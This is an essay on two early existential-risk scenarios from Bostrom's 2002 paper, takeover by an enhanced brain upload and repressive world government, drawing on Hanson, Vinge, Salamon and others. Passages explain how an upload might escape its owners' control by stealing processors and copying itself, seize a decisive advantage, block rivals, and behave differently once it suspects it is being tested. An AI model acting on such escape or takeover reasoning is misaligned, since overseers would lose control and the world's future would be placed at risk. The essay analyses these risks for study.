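# Takeover by an enhanced upload and repressive world government: two early scenarios of permanent rule by narrow values

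## The 2002 list of existential risks and the place of the two scenarios

An existential risk is a threat that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, gave the term its best-known definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper that lists 23 such risks, including four catch-all entries for unforeseen dangers. Most of the entries concern extinction or collapse, but two describe permanent rule by narrow values in a world with very advanced technology. In one, a single human mind that has been transferred to a computer and enhanced takes over the world, and in the other, an intolerant world government does. People or their descendants may survive in both scenarios, but Bostrom still classed them as existential risks, along with nuclear holocaust and engineered plagues, because his definition covers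 a permanent loss of potential as well as extinction.

### Bostrom's readers in 2001 and 2002

Bostrom first presented the material in April 2001, in a talk at a weekend gathering of the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford centre he later founded, lists the talk as *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches: How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong*. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had set up the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology, by which Drexler meant machines that build things atom by atom. According to the Foresight Institute's programme, Drexler opened both days with an overview of the field, and the Singularity Institute, a young organisation concerned with smarter-than-human AI, had a session on the Saturday evening. In May, Bostrom (2001) announced a written version of *Existential Risks* on the Extropians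 mailing list, an online forum for futurist ideas, and mentioned that he would give the paper again at the Transvision conference in Berlin.

Many of these people called themselves transhumanists. In *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), Bostrom had described their outlook as rejecting the assumption, behind almost all political thinking, that human nature stays the same while tools and institutions change. He and the philosopher David Pearce had also founded the journal itself in 1998, as the Journal of Transhumanism, according to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*. By July 2001 it had become the Journal of Evolution and Technology. Its editor, Mark Walker (2001), explained on a mailing list that the name changed because he had found the word "transhumanism" to be a real conversation stopper at a philosophy congress.

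Bostrom's first readers needed little persuading that minds might one day run on computers, but he could warn them that a future with the technologies they hoped for might still end in existential catastrophe, in several different ways. He also wanted researchers to study existential risks, and complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly.

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, trace existential risk studies as a unified subject to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier writers had mostly considered one threat at a time and asked whether it could kill everyone or bring down civilization. Bostrom considered the threats together and asked whether each would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential.

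### Scope, intensity and permanence

Bostrom began with a grid whose two dimensions are scope, the number of people at risk, and intensity, how badly the event would affect each of them. An endurable event may do great damage, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal event kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance to live the kind of life they aspire to.

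| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | A genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

A terminal outcome can leave its victims alive. Bostrom's examples were a lifetime prison sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a people. The bottom right cell covers terminal outcomes for everyone. These are existential risks, which he defined as risks where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

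The word "permanently" is essential here. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable on the global scale, because humanity could eventually recover. (For the people it persecuted it would be terminal.) He said much the same of stifling religious or cultural eras, even worldwide ones, provided they pass. By the same reasoning, a Reich that never ended would be an existential disaster, even if it were no crueler from day to day than one that lasted a decade.

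This means that anyone who argues that a particular takeover would be existential has to show both that a person or a party could seize the world and that they would keep it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction, and argues that a claim of permanence needs evidence beyond whatever establishes severe harm. Such evidence may be hard to find even after a takeover. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points out, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), that somebody living just after a global totalitarian takeover could not know for certain whether the dictatorship would last. They could still judge that it probably would, which is enough for a concept of risk.

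Bostrom treated risk as a matter of judgement under uncertainty. His first example of a man-made existential risk was the first test of an atomic bomb, because some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but he argued that it was still a risk because people had to decide based on the knowledge they had.

Bostrom thought that existential risks call for a different way of thinking from ordinary risks. Societies learned to handle fires and epidemics by suffering them and adjusting afterwards. An existential disaster would leave no chance to adjust, he noted, so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. They will probably pay too little, because global safety is a public good that markets undersupply, and because nobody has witnessed such a disaster and learned to fear it.

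### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Three of the four categories depend on the idea of a posthuman society. Bostrom used the term for a society of technologically enhanced beings that we might one day become, with much greater intellectual and physical capacities than ours and much longer lives. He sorted existential disasters by how far humanity gets toward such a society, and took two of the category names from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

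- A bang is a relatively sudden extinction, by accident or by intent. Example: a terrorist releases an engineered virus that kills everyone.
- A crunch leaves people alive but prevents them for good from becoming posthuman. Example: civilization collapses, and the survivors cannot rebuild it because their ancestors have used up the coal, oil and ores that were easy to reach.
- A shriek is a future in which some form of posthumanity does arise, but one that realizes only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Example: the first superintelligent machine takes over and carries out faulty goals that its makers gave it by mistake.
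- A whimper starts with a posthuman civilization, which then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have almost or entirely disappeared. Example: competition favours beings that spend nothing on play, or on anything else unproductive, and they crowd out the rest.

The shrieks, in Bostrom's order, are these:

1. Take-over by a transcending upload
2. Flawed superintelligence
3. Repressive totalitarian global regime
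4. Something unforeseen

An upload is a mind that has been moved from a biological brain to a computer. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom described the procedure in three steps: scan a particular brain in sufficient detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, then run the whole structure on a powerful computer. The technique is now usually called brain emulation. If it worked, the original person's memory and personality would continue as software, though transhumanists disagreed about whether that person would thereby have survived. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and a transcending upload is an upload that has become superintelligent through enhancement. It starts out with a particular person's loyalties and grudges, whereas the machine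 in the second entry has whatever goals its programmers managed to write.

The third entry does not require a new kind of mind, though Bostrom added that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could conceivably set up such a regime. He placed a similar scenario among the crunches, in which a misguided world government permanently halts technological progress. The two differ in whether the regime lets its subjects, or at least its rulers, become posthuman. If it does, but then permits only a small part of what a posthuman world could contain, the result is a shriek.

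In the paper's appendix, Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with only one independent decision-maker at the highest level. A victorious upload and a global dictatorship would both be singletons, but so would a democratic world government. Bostrom thought that a singleton of some kind might be the only way to prevent the whimper of runaway competition.

### How a civilization can survive and still lose almost everything

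A thriving, technologically mature world can count as a catastrophe if it is worth far less than the best future humanity could achieve, though this sounds perverse. Suppose that best future has a value of 100, immediate and painless extinction has a value of 0, and a future in which somebody takes over the world and holds it forever has a value of 1. Extinction would then be a loss of 100 points, and the takeover a loss of 99. A 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 10 points, and a 10% chance of the takeover is an expected loss of 9.9. Anyone who accepts this scale and worries about extinction ought to worry nearly as much about the takeover.

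The world worth 1 point in the example need not be miserable. William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the long-term future, stresses in *Better Futures* (2025) that a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of the best that people could feasibly reach. In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, into a future worth on average 10% of the best feasible one. Removing every danger to survival would then add 2 points out of 100, while raising the value of the surviving futures to the maximum would add 72. A shriek could also be worth less than zero, and so be worse than extinction, if the world were built around one ruler's cruelty.

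Bostrom gave no threshold for how large a loss must be to count as existential, only the words "drastically" and "extremely narrow". Under a more exact definition that Greaves examines, an event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers the expected value of humanity's future by more than some large fraction of the drop that immediate extinction would cause. She suggests that either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable fraction. A takeover that leaves 1 point out of 100 meets both thresholds, while one that leaves 20 meets only the 50% threshold. Greaves measures the loss against the value humanity could have expected beforehand, so the baseline also matters. If it was only 10 points, as in MacAskill's illustration, a takeover that leaves 5 destroys half the expected value.

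The weakness of the shriek category is that its scope depends heavily on what counts as desirable. Bostrom admitted that we cannot tell which futures are shrieks until we know this, though he thought some scenarios would qualify on most reasonable views. He noted that if a large part of what makes a posthuman future desirable is that people now alive get to see it, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died first. The exceptions would be a breakthrough in life extension or widespread use of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom left open whether desirability does depend on people now alive seeing that future.

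Beard and Torres trace the paper's outlook to two commitments that many people do not share. One is total utilitarianism, the view that more happy lives make a better world, so the absence of trillions of possible future people counts as an immense loss. They quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's reply that utilitarians favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The other is transhumanism, which is built into the paper's definitions. Under them, a humanity that lived contentedly for a million years without enhancing itself would have suffered a crunch.

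The case against a permanent tyranny depends less on these commitments than the case against the other risks on the list. Greaves observes that people who doubt that extinction would be very bad are still likely to see a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. In the takeover she describes, most future people would live in very poor conditions. Her point seems right for the versions of both scenarios in which most people live badly. But if an upload or a world government kept everyone content within narrow limits, the objection would rest almost entirely on the better worlds that never came about, and a reader who gives those no weight would have little reason to call the outcome a disaster.

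### The odds as Bostrom saw them in 2002

Bostrom wrote that, in his subjective opinion, setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% would be "misguided" and the best estimate might be considerably higher. He reached this view by weighing the separate dangers together with some general arguments, such as what the absence of visible alien civilizations might imply about our own prospects. He showed no calculation and gave no time frame.

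Other well-known estimates from the field measure different things, so subtracting one from another reveals nothing about takeovers. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put civilization's chance of surviving the next hundred years at perhaps 50%, according to Beard and Torres, who consider the number to be of little scientific value. The philosopher Toby Ord later gave a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites this estimate along with Ord's shorter definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

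Bostrom did not break down the 25%, and he gave no figure for the upload scenario or the repressive regime. He wrote that the shrieks "appear to have substantial probability" and that a crunch seemed much less likely than a bang. He also warned of a "good-story bias", a tendency to overrate whatever would make a good film. He did not apply this warning to his shrieks, but it presumably holds for world dictatorship too, which is an old theme in fiction (he cites Huxley's *Brave New World* for the crunch version).

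Bostrom remarked that the order of entries within each category roughly indicates their relative probability. This suggests that in 2002 he thought a takeover by an enhanced upload was the most likely of the shrieks, followed by flawed superintelligence and then the repressive regime. But the upload scenario supposes that uploads arrive before human-level artificial intelligence, and he did not say how likely he thought that was.

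## One enhanced upload takes over the world

Bostrom described the takeover by a transcending upload in two short paragraphs. They begin with a supposition and move through steps that "could" or "may well" follow. As a list of separate premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Uploads arrive before human-level AI.
2. An upload is much easier to enhance than a biological brain.
3. Beyond a certain point enhancement feeds on itself, because a smarter upload is better at making itself smarter.
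4. This runaway process is sudden.
5. One upload becomes superintelligent while everybody else stays at a roughly human level.
6. Its intelligence gives it correspondingly great power.
7. It wants to keep others from uploading, and does so.
8. Its preferences are narrow, so the world it makes contains only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable.

Eight premises may be unlikely to all be true even when each one looks fairly likely. For illustration, if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all eight are true would be about 17%.

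Bostrom nevertheless ranked this scenario first among the shrieks. He meant such rankings loosely, and had offered his order for the bangs more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion. The ranking also does not show that he considered uploads a greater danger than AI overall, because he split the danger from AI between two categories. A badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone is fourth among the bangs, while one that builds a narrow posthuman world is among the shrieks.

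Progress in AI since 2002 has made the first premise, that uploads would arrive before human-level AI, look much less likely. The rest of the argument depends on it, because an upload that arrived later would have to compete with software that engineers could probably improve more easily than a copied brain.

### Earlier versions of the idea

By 2002 futurists were familiar with the parts of the scenario. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would therefore design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

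In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described moving a human mind into a machine. As *Pattern Identity* summarizes it, a robot surgeon lays a hand covered with microscopic instruments on a patient's exposed brain and scans the first few millimetres. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagined a gentler version, in which electronic parts replace an ageing brain bit by bit as it fails. He expected the resulting minds to have to earn a living in a market full of AIs, not to rule anybody. Burdened with a simulated body, a human mind there would be as clumsy as a deep-sea diver among dolphins.

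The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, came closer to Bostrom's worry. He thought that enhancing people was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped it would also be safer. But humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them see competition as deadly, and he concluded that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Neither essay has one upload taking over the world, an idea that Bostrom added.

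### How much an upload could improve

Bostrom named three ways to enhance an upload: run it faster, give it more computing resources, or streamline its architecture. Running it faster takes only a faster computer. Streamlining is much harder because it requires knowing what to change, and uploads might exist before anyone knows that.

In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay that Bostrom cites, Robin Hanson (1994) argued that engineers could copy a whole brain while knowing little about its larger organization, as long as they had learned how synapses and brain cells behave. He compared this to programmers moving a program to a new kind of computer, who need to understand the language it is written in but not how the program works. Hanson expected the era of uploads to end once people learned enough about the brain's larger organization to modify minds substantially. On this view, the first upload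 would be a person running on unfamiliar hardware, without the knowledge needed to improve itself.

Anna Salamon gave a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She compared the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that any change may break something elsewhere. She added that trial and error can succeed without understanding, as evolution did. Researchers could try many variations on an emulation, keep one that worked and copy it at once to all their hardware. This is an advantage over brain surgery, where a failed experiment may ruin the only copy. But someone would still have to spend time with each variant to find out whether it thought better or had just become odd.

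Speed alone would give an upload some advantage. Vinge called a human-level mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it amounted to much, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The comparison seems unfair because humans, unlike dogs, accumulate knowledge. People of ordinary intelligence built modern science in a few centuries, and a fast upload could experience centuries while much less time passed for everyone else.

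A mind might not stay sane and flexible for that long. Hanson suggested that uploads might go crazy, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. Restarting from an earlier backup would undo this decline, but the upload would lose everything it had learned since then, except what it had left in notes for itself.

### The feedback argument

To become superintelligent, an upload needs each improvement to make the next one easier or larger. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's reasoning with three levels of ability. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there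 is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

Chalmers used brain emulation to support the first of these premises, but it supports the second much less. Emulating an average person produces AI in his sense, but getting from there to AI+ requires the kind of redesign that may be hard to do on a copied brain. Running the emulation faster would not make it AI+ either, because he stipulated that greater speed does not count as greater intelligence.

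Faster hardware could also produce a feedback loop, which Chalmers called a speed explosion. If computers double in speed for every two years of work their designers put in, and the designers run on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. Physical laws would limit the speed, though probably at a level far above human speed. Chip manufacturing is a more immediate obstacle, because designers who think twice as fast do not make a chip plant work twice as fast, and a lone upload would depend on other people's plants.

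Good's reasoning also doesn't establish how large each improvement would be. If every version of an upload can design a better one, but the improvements are worth 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. A runaway requires the upload's ability to grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and nobody can measure either yet because uploads don't exist.

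### What three months' lead is worth

A simple model, which is not Bostrom's, illustrates how much the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback. Let an upload's ability, I, start at 1 and grow according to dI/dt = I^(1+a), with time in years. The number a sets how strongly ability speeds up its own growth. A rival upload begins the same process three months after the leader.

If a = 0, ability grows at a constant percentage rate, so I = e^t. The leader's ability stays e^0.25, or about 1.28, times the rival's. If a = 1, the percentage rate rises in proportion to ability, and I = 1/(1 − t). The leader then reaches 10 after about eleven months, when the rival is at 2.9. Five weeks later the leader reaches 100, while the rival is only at 3.8.

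| Feedback (a) | Rival's ability when the leader reaches 10 | Rival's ability when the leader reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 9.2 | 97.5 |
| 0 | 7.8 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

With a = 1, the formula gives infinite ability after one year, so it can only describe growth before some physical limit applies. But it shows how one upload might become superintelligent while a rival that started a few months later was still close to human level. With weak or negative feedback, both would become superintelligent at almost the same time.

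The pace of growth matters as well as its shape. If a = 0 but both uploads improve ten times as fast, a three-month lead puts the first upload ahead by a factor of 12 instead of 1.28. Fast hardware also extends a lead, because emulations that run a thousand times faster than people get 250 years of thinking time in three months. Salamon noted that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb, and that a project with the same lead in emulation could have 4,000 years of thinking time at that speed, which she hoped it would spend on safety.

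In every row of the table, though, the rival is only three months behind. If the leader stops improving at 100, the rival reaches 100 three months later unless someone prevents it. Even the most explosive growth therefore gives the leader only temporary superiority. To make its position permanent, the leader has to use that time to stop everyone else from catching up.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* notes that two earlier technological leads, Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, eroded through imitation, the spread of knowledge and diminishing returns, but it also raises the possibility that a lead in AI might compound instead. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, it might, because whoever is ahead pulls further ahead if growth keeps accelerating, as in the rows where a is above zero. That argument concerns national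 economies. An upload might be harder to imitate than a country because it could do its research alone, with no staff to leak the results. But a rival would mainly need the method for scanning and emulating a brain, which the engineers who made the first upload would already know.

How suddenly this happened would also depend on which technology came last. If scanning and neuroscience were ready before computers were powerful enough, the first uploads would be slow and expensive, and several projects would probably produce them at about the same time. If computers were already fast and cheap when someone learned to emulate a brain, the first upload could run far faster than any human from its first day. For this reason, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be safer if it came sooner. They also suggested, with less confidence, that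 scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them would be safer, because there would be more emulations at the start. Hanson had likewise warned that delay would make the transition more abrupt.

### From intelligence to power

Bostrom wrote that a transcending upload could use its intelligence to invent new technologies and perfect designs for nanotechnology, for example. If nanotechnology were mature, a good design would be nearly a finished product. Otherwise, the upload would need laboratories, materials and people willing to help. It would also have to wait for physical processes. A one-day experiment would seem to take almost three years to a mind running a thousand times faster than ours.

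An upload also starts out as a program on somebody else's computer, and the owner can switch it off. Vinge did not think this would contain it for long. He asked readers to imagine that they are locked in a house and have years to plan an escape from captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Eckersley and Sandberg judged emulation comparatively safe if computer security is good enough for owners to keep control of their processors, and more likely to destabilize world politics if processing time is easy to steal.

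Stolen processors would be especially useful to an upload because it could copy itself onto them. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* lists copying and speed as reasons uploads might become very powerful, and Salamon thought that a clan of copies of one person might take over by economic means or by hacking. Copying also partly answers the objection that a lone mind needs helpers, though Bostrom did not mention it in this scenario. With enough copies, an upload might gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, which writers on the subject now call a decisive strategic advantage.

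### A motive for shutting others out

The upload in the scenario is "bent on preventing others" from uploading, and its motive could as easily be fear as malice. An upload that had been through a runaway would know that the next person to upload could go through one too. In the model above, a rival needs only three months to catch up, so an upload that waited to find out whether the newcomer was trustworthy might lose its chance to act.

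Bostrom defended similar reasoning for states elsewhere in the paper. He imagined that a laboratory has just developed advanced nanotechnology, at a time when destructive replicating machines are much easier to build than defences against them. Responsible countries would then have to stop the technology from spreading, by force if persuasion failed. He wanted the restrictions to be temporary and the force to be no greater than necessary. An upload with equally good intentions could reach the same conclusion about uploading, but nobody would be in a position to tell it that the emergency was over.

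It is therefore one of the easier premises to accept that an upload far enough ahead to stop others would want to do so. The argument depends mostly on the claims that the runaway is sudden enough to leave a single upload far ahead of everyone else, and that this upload's preferences would be so narrow that it would waste most of the world's potential.

### A person's character instead of a programmer's mistake

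The second claim separates this scenario from flawed superintelligence. In Bostrom's example of a badly programmed machine, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Nobody wanted that result, which happened because the programmers failed to write down what they meant.

Engineers could make an upload flawlessly and still cause a disaster if the person they copied was vain or vindictive. Choosing a better person might prevent this, but better programming would not.

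Writers disagree about whether a human mind is the safer starting point. Salamon saw it as an advantage of emulations that they are a relatively known quantity and share our values, though she admitted that this has its downsides. Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon". People sometimes want others to suffer, while a machine with a mistaken goal has no particular reason to want that. This may be why Bostrom wrote that an egoistical upload's world could be "worse than worthless".

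Even so, he left open in his recommendations whether it might be important to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than AI. He conceded in a note that enhancing intelligence can make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions, but he still thought the technology was well worth promoting.

### Changes of value under enhancement

Bostrom wrote that a successful upload would keep the original person's values, but a real one might not. Hanson expected models that were not quite good enough, such as ones that handled the hormonal control of emotion badly, to go crazy or attempt suicide. Engineers would notice that, but they might miss a smaller error that made the upload a little less capable of pity while leaving it able to work and talk normally.

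Enhancement would bring further changes. Salamon warned that edited brains can become inhuman fast, and Moravec described how this could happen through steps that each seem sensible. An uploaded mind first discards its simulated body, which takes a lot of computing power to run. It then replaces the parts that interpret sights and sounds with simpler programs. Finally, it swaps some of its innermost mental processes for better ones bought from AIs. Moravec thought no one could still call the resulting mind human.

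Vinge saw a similar problem in growth. A mind that lives indefinitely has to grow, or it will start repeating itself, and he wondered what sympathy it could have for its earlier self once it had grown great enough. If it lost that sympathy, it would probably not keep much for people who had never been enhanced.

The feedback loop makes this worse, because each version of the upload designs the next. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each revision has a 2% chance of damaging some value that matters. After 50 revisions, the chance that no such value has been damaged is about 36%.

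Saved copies offer some protection. Salamon pointed out that an upload whose goals had begun to shift could restore itself from a backup, and that Big Brother could use the same method to keep someone's goals where he wanted them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that emulation would make it possible to preserve entire human minds and ask them about future choices. An upload could keep a copy of its unenhanced self and consult it before each change. But the earlier self might not understand the proposal, and the enhanced version would decide how to phrase the question and whether to follow the answer.

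Such checks also take time. An upload three months ahead of its rival would lose that lead if it paused for three months to test a revision, so it would be tempted to skip the test. A close race would therefore make a change of values more likely, even in an upload that began with good intentions and knew about the danger.

### Who would be uploaded first

If the upload's character matters this much, so does the choice of whom to upload first. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, cite Bostrom's scenario when they call for screening potential uploads, particularly the first ones. They are concerned with people who have very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others and caring little about morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They argue that such people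 often gain power, partly because they want it so much.

Screening would be difficult. Althaus and Baumann observe that doctors usually diagnose these traits in people who have committed crimes or had a crisis, so the most dangerous people, who are charming and self-controlled, go unnoticed. A clever candidate can lie on a questionnaire or in an interview, and may have fooled former colleagues too. Brain scans might be harder to cheat, but researchers would have to develop the tests largely on diagnosed psychopaths, who are not typical of those who avoid detection. A government could also misuse screening by falsely branding its opponents as psychopaths.

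Emulation might make a better test possible. Salamon noted that researchers could test an upload repeatedly, starting it each time from the same saved state so that it had no memory of earlier trials. They could offer it a bribe, for example, or put a helpless enemy in its power. Voters and employers cannot test candidates this way. The method would work only until the upload became smart enough to guess that it was being tested, and many people would object to treating a conscious person like this.

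The project might not be free to choose whom to upload first. Hanson thought that many of the first uploads could be cryonics patients, if it was easier to get legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains. The first upload would then be someone who had happened to sign up for freezing decades earlier. If the procedure destroyed the brain, it might attract living volunteers who were dying, but also people with an unusual appetite for immortality or power. A rich founder might pay for the whole project to go first.

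Althaus and Baumann accept that their historical evidence is weak, since ideology and political instability may explain atrocities better than leaders' personalities do, and historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm. The upload scenario could still hold even if these doubts are justified. A dictator needs generals and officials, who can refuse an order or organize a coup, and he eventually dies. An upload that needed no supporters would face none of these limits, so its personality would matter much more than Stalin's did.

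They also warn that competition among uploads could undo the benefits of screening, because the people chosen at the start might lose ground to others. If a single upload took over, there would be no competition, and a mistake in choosing that person would be permanent.

### Whether a decent person would rule generously

Most people are not sadists, and the upload might be kind. Some autocrats have used their power fairly well. Althaus and Baumann mention Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Gorbachev and Juan Carlos of Spain. An upload that controlled a technologically mature world would also have enough resources to be generous. If it kept half of all resources for its own projects and let everyone else use the rest, perhaps half the value of the future would survive. A loss of that size would not count as an existential catastrophe by the stricter of the two thresholds Greaves considers.

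This objection has some force. The upload in the scenario is "egoistical", and the conclusion does not follow for one that is not. It seems wrong to assume that a randomly chosen person with absolute power would leave the world almost worthless.

But the favourable examples are less reassuring than they look. People admire Juan Carlos and Gorbachev largely for giving power away. Juan Carlos helped Spain become a democracy, and Gorbachev loosened the state's control. Marcus Aurelius left the Roman Empire to his son Commodus, who was one of its worst rulers. An upload that never died would avoid the problem of succession, but if it ruled badly, death would not end its rule.

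Even a kind upload could impose narrow values. It might sincerely believe that everybody would be happier with a particular religion and forbid the others, or believe that some ways of living were degrading and forbid those for people's own good. In an ordinary society, people can argue with a ruler, disobey, or show by example that the ruler is mistaken. Under the upload, they could do so only as far as it allowed, and it might have little reason to take objections seriously from people so much less intelligent than itself.

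A decent upload's safest course would be to let other people upload and enhance themselves too, under rules that it could not change alone. It would have to accept the risk of rivals, some perhaps worse than itself, even though it could still easily prevent that risk. It would also have to act early, because enhancement might change its willingness to share power.

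## Many copies of a few uploads: Hanson and Shulman

In his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson described a future shaped by the ease of copying uploads. Billions of copies of a small number of people compete for work, and no upload rules the world. The values that spread are those that help a copy support itself. Carl Shulman started from similar assumptions in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), but argued that competition would favour groups of copies whose members were willing to die for the group. Such a group might be able to take over the world even if none of its members were superintelligent.

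### Copying until wages fall

If engineers can copy brains but cannot yet redesign them, the easiest way to get more skilled work out of uploads is to run more of them. A copy of a trained adult can start work at once, while a child takes about twenty years to raise and train. Hanson therefore expected the upload population to grow as fast as factories could build computers and bodies for uploads, as long as someone paid for them.

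Hanson asks what an uploaded contract lawyer would do if somebody offered to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start with nothing. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which would depend on whether it could earn enough to meet some minimum standard of living. If wages were high enough, she might agree even if the copy had to start out in debt for its own hardware.

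As an example with invented figures, suppose that clients spend $1 billion a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, and that a lawyer earns $100,000 a year. Running an upload costs $10,000 a year in power, cooling and repairs, and a new copy also pays $5,000 a year in interest on the $50,000 cost of its hardware. Two equally good lawyers, Ruth and Paul, have become uploads. Ruth thinks a copy's life is worth living only if it has $25,000 a year left to spend on itself, but Paul would settle for $3,000.

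| Yearly wage | Lawyers that clients can afford | Who is still willing to make copies |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10,000 | Ruth and Paul |
| $40,000 | 25,000 | Paul |
| $18,000 | about 55,600 | Nobody |

Ruth stops when the wage reaches $40,000, and Paul carries on until it reaches $18,000. By then there are more than five times as many lawyers, most of them may be copies of Paul, and few human lawyers can live on the pay. A hundred more people with Ruth's standards would make no difference, because Paul's copies alone are enough to bring the wage down. Hanson concluded that pay in such a trade would quickly fall to nearly the lowest level that any capable upload would accept, and that copies of that upload would make up a large share of the workers. The exception is a trade with so few willing uploads that they can agree to keep wages up.

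Hanson expected uploads to replace workers in some trades later than in others. Uploads without good bodies would replace programmers before janitors, and a million copies of one mind might think too much alike for creative work. People also learn most jobs from their colleagues, who at first would mostly be human and slow. But even if nobody in a trade had uploaded, an upload from another field could enter it by borrowing money, learning the trade once and then making copies.

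Hanson thought that total wealth would rise so much that most people could stop working and still get richer, as long as they owned something besides their ability to work. In the example, 50,000 copies of Paul would pay $250 million a year in interest, and some of the lenders might be ordinary people with shares in an investment fund. If voters forced the government to act, Hanson wanted it to tax uploads and compensate people who lost their jobs, because a ban would make everyone poorer. People whose only asset was a job would depend on such a bargain, and he admitted that political systems often fail to reach one.

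### Whose values would spread

Paul and Ruth are equally good at the work, so Paul has most of the copies because of his values. Hanson thought the same would happen throughout the economy, and that the most common values would soon be those of the few early uploads willing to work for the lowest pay. This kind of evolution has had little effect on human values in recent centuries because the world has changed much faster than human generations pass. Uploads could multiply as quickly as the world changed, and a copy would inherit its original's values far more reliably than a child inherits a parent's.

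Investors could speed this up by lending to capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they would be the most likely to repay. Hanson suspected that some would also try to alter an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs or torture, starting again from the same saved state whenever an attempt failed. He did not advocate this, and he hoped that people's values already varied enough to make it unnecessary.

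Hanson expected that in the long run selection would favour whatever earned a family of copies the most money to spend on further copies. He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible or to copy themselves wildly. An upload that made copies just because it liked company would become numerous for a while and then fall behind. A successful family would pay for leisure that improved its work, give up pleasures that did not, and take risks that most people would refuse. A copy sent to try a risky business might well run out of money and lose its hardware. An upload that considered this no worse than forgetting a drunken party would try more such ventures than one that considered it death.

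Hanson suggested that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. This could happen if scanning a new brain cost far more than copying an existing upload, or if computers were already so cheap that even the earliest uploads ran very fast. The first people to upload would then have much more experience than later ones, and employers would already know how well they worked. He argued that if politicians delayed uploading, the change would be more unequal as well as more sudden, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. This seems right if nothing else happens during the delay. But if governments used the delay to pay for scans of thousands of different people, and released all the uploads at once, the first few dozen would have no head start.

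In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes disagreed about how much of this a government should try to prevent. Hughes called the scenario a version of runaway AI with "individual viral egos" in place of a single machine, and regarded both as existential risks. He wanted limits on copying and laws such as one reserving 30% of each upload's processing time for its own enrichment. Hanson replied that a large rise in wages would prevent most uploads from existing. He considered that a serious loss because he thought it good to create people whose lives are worth living.

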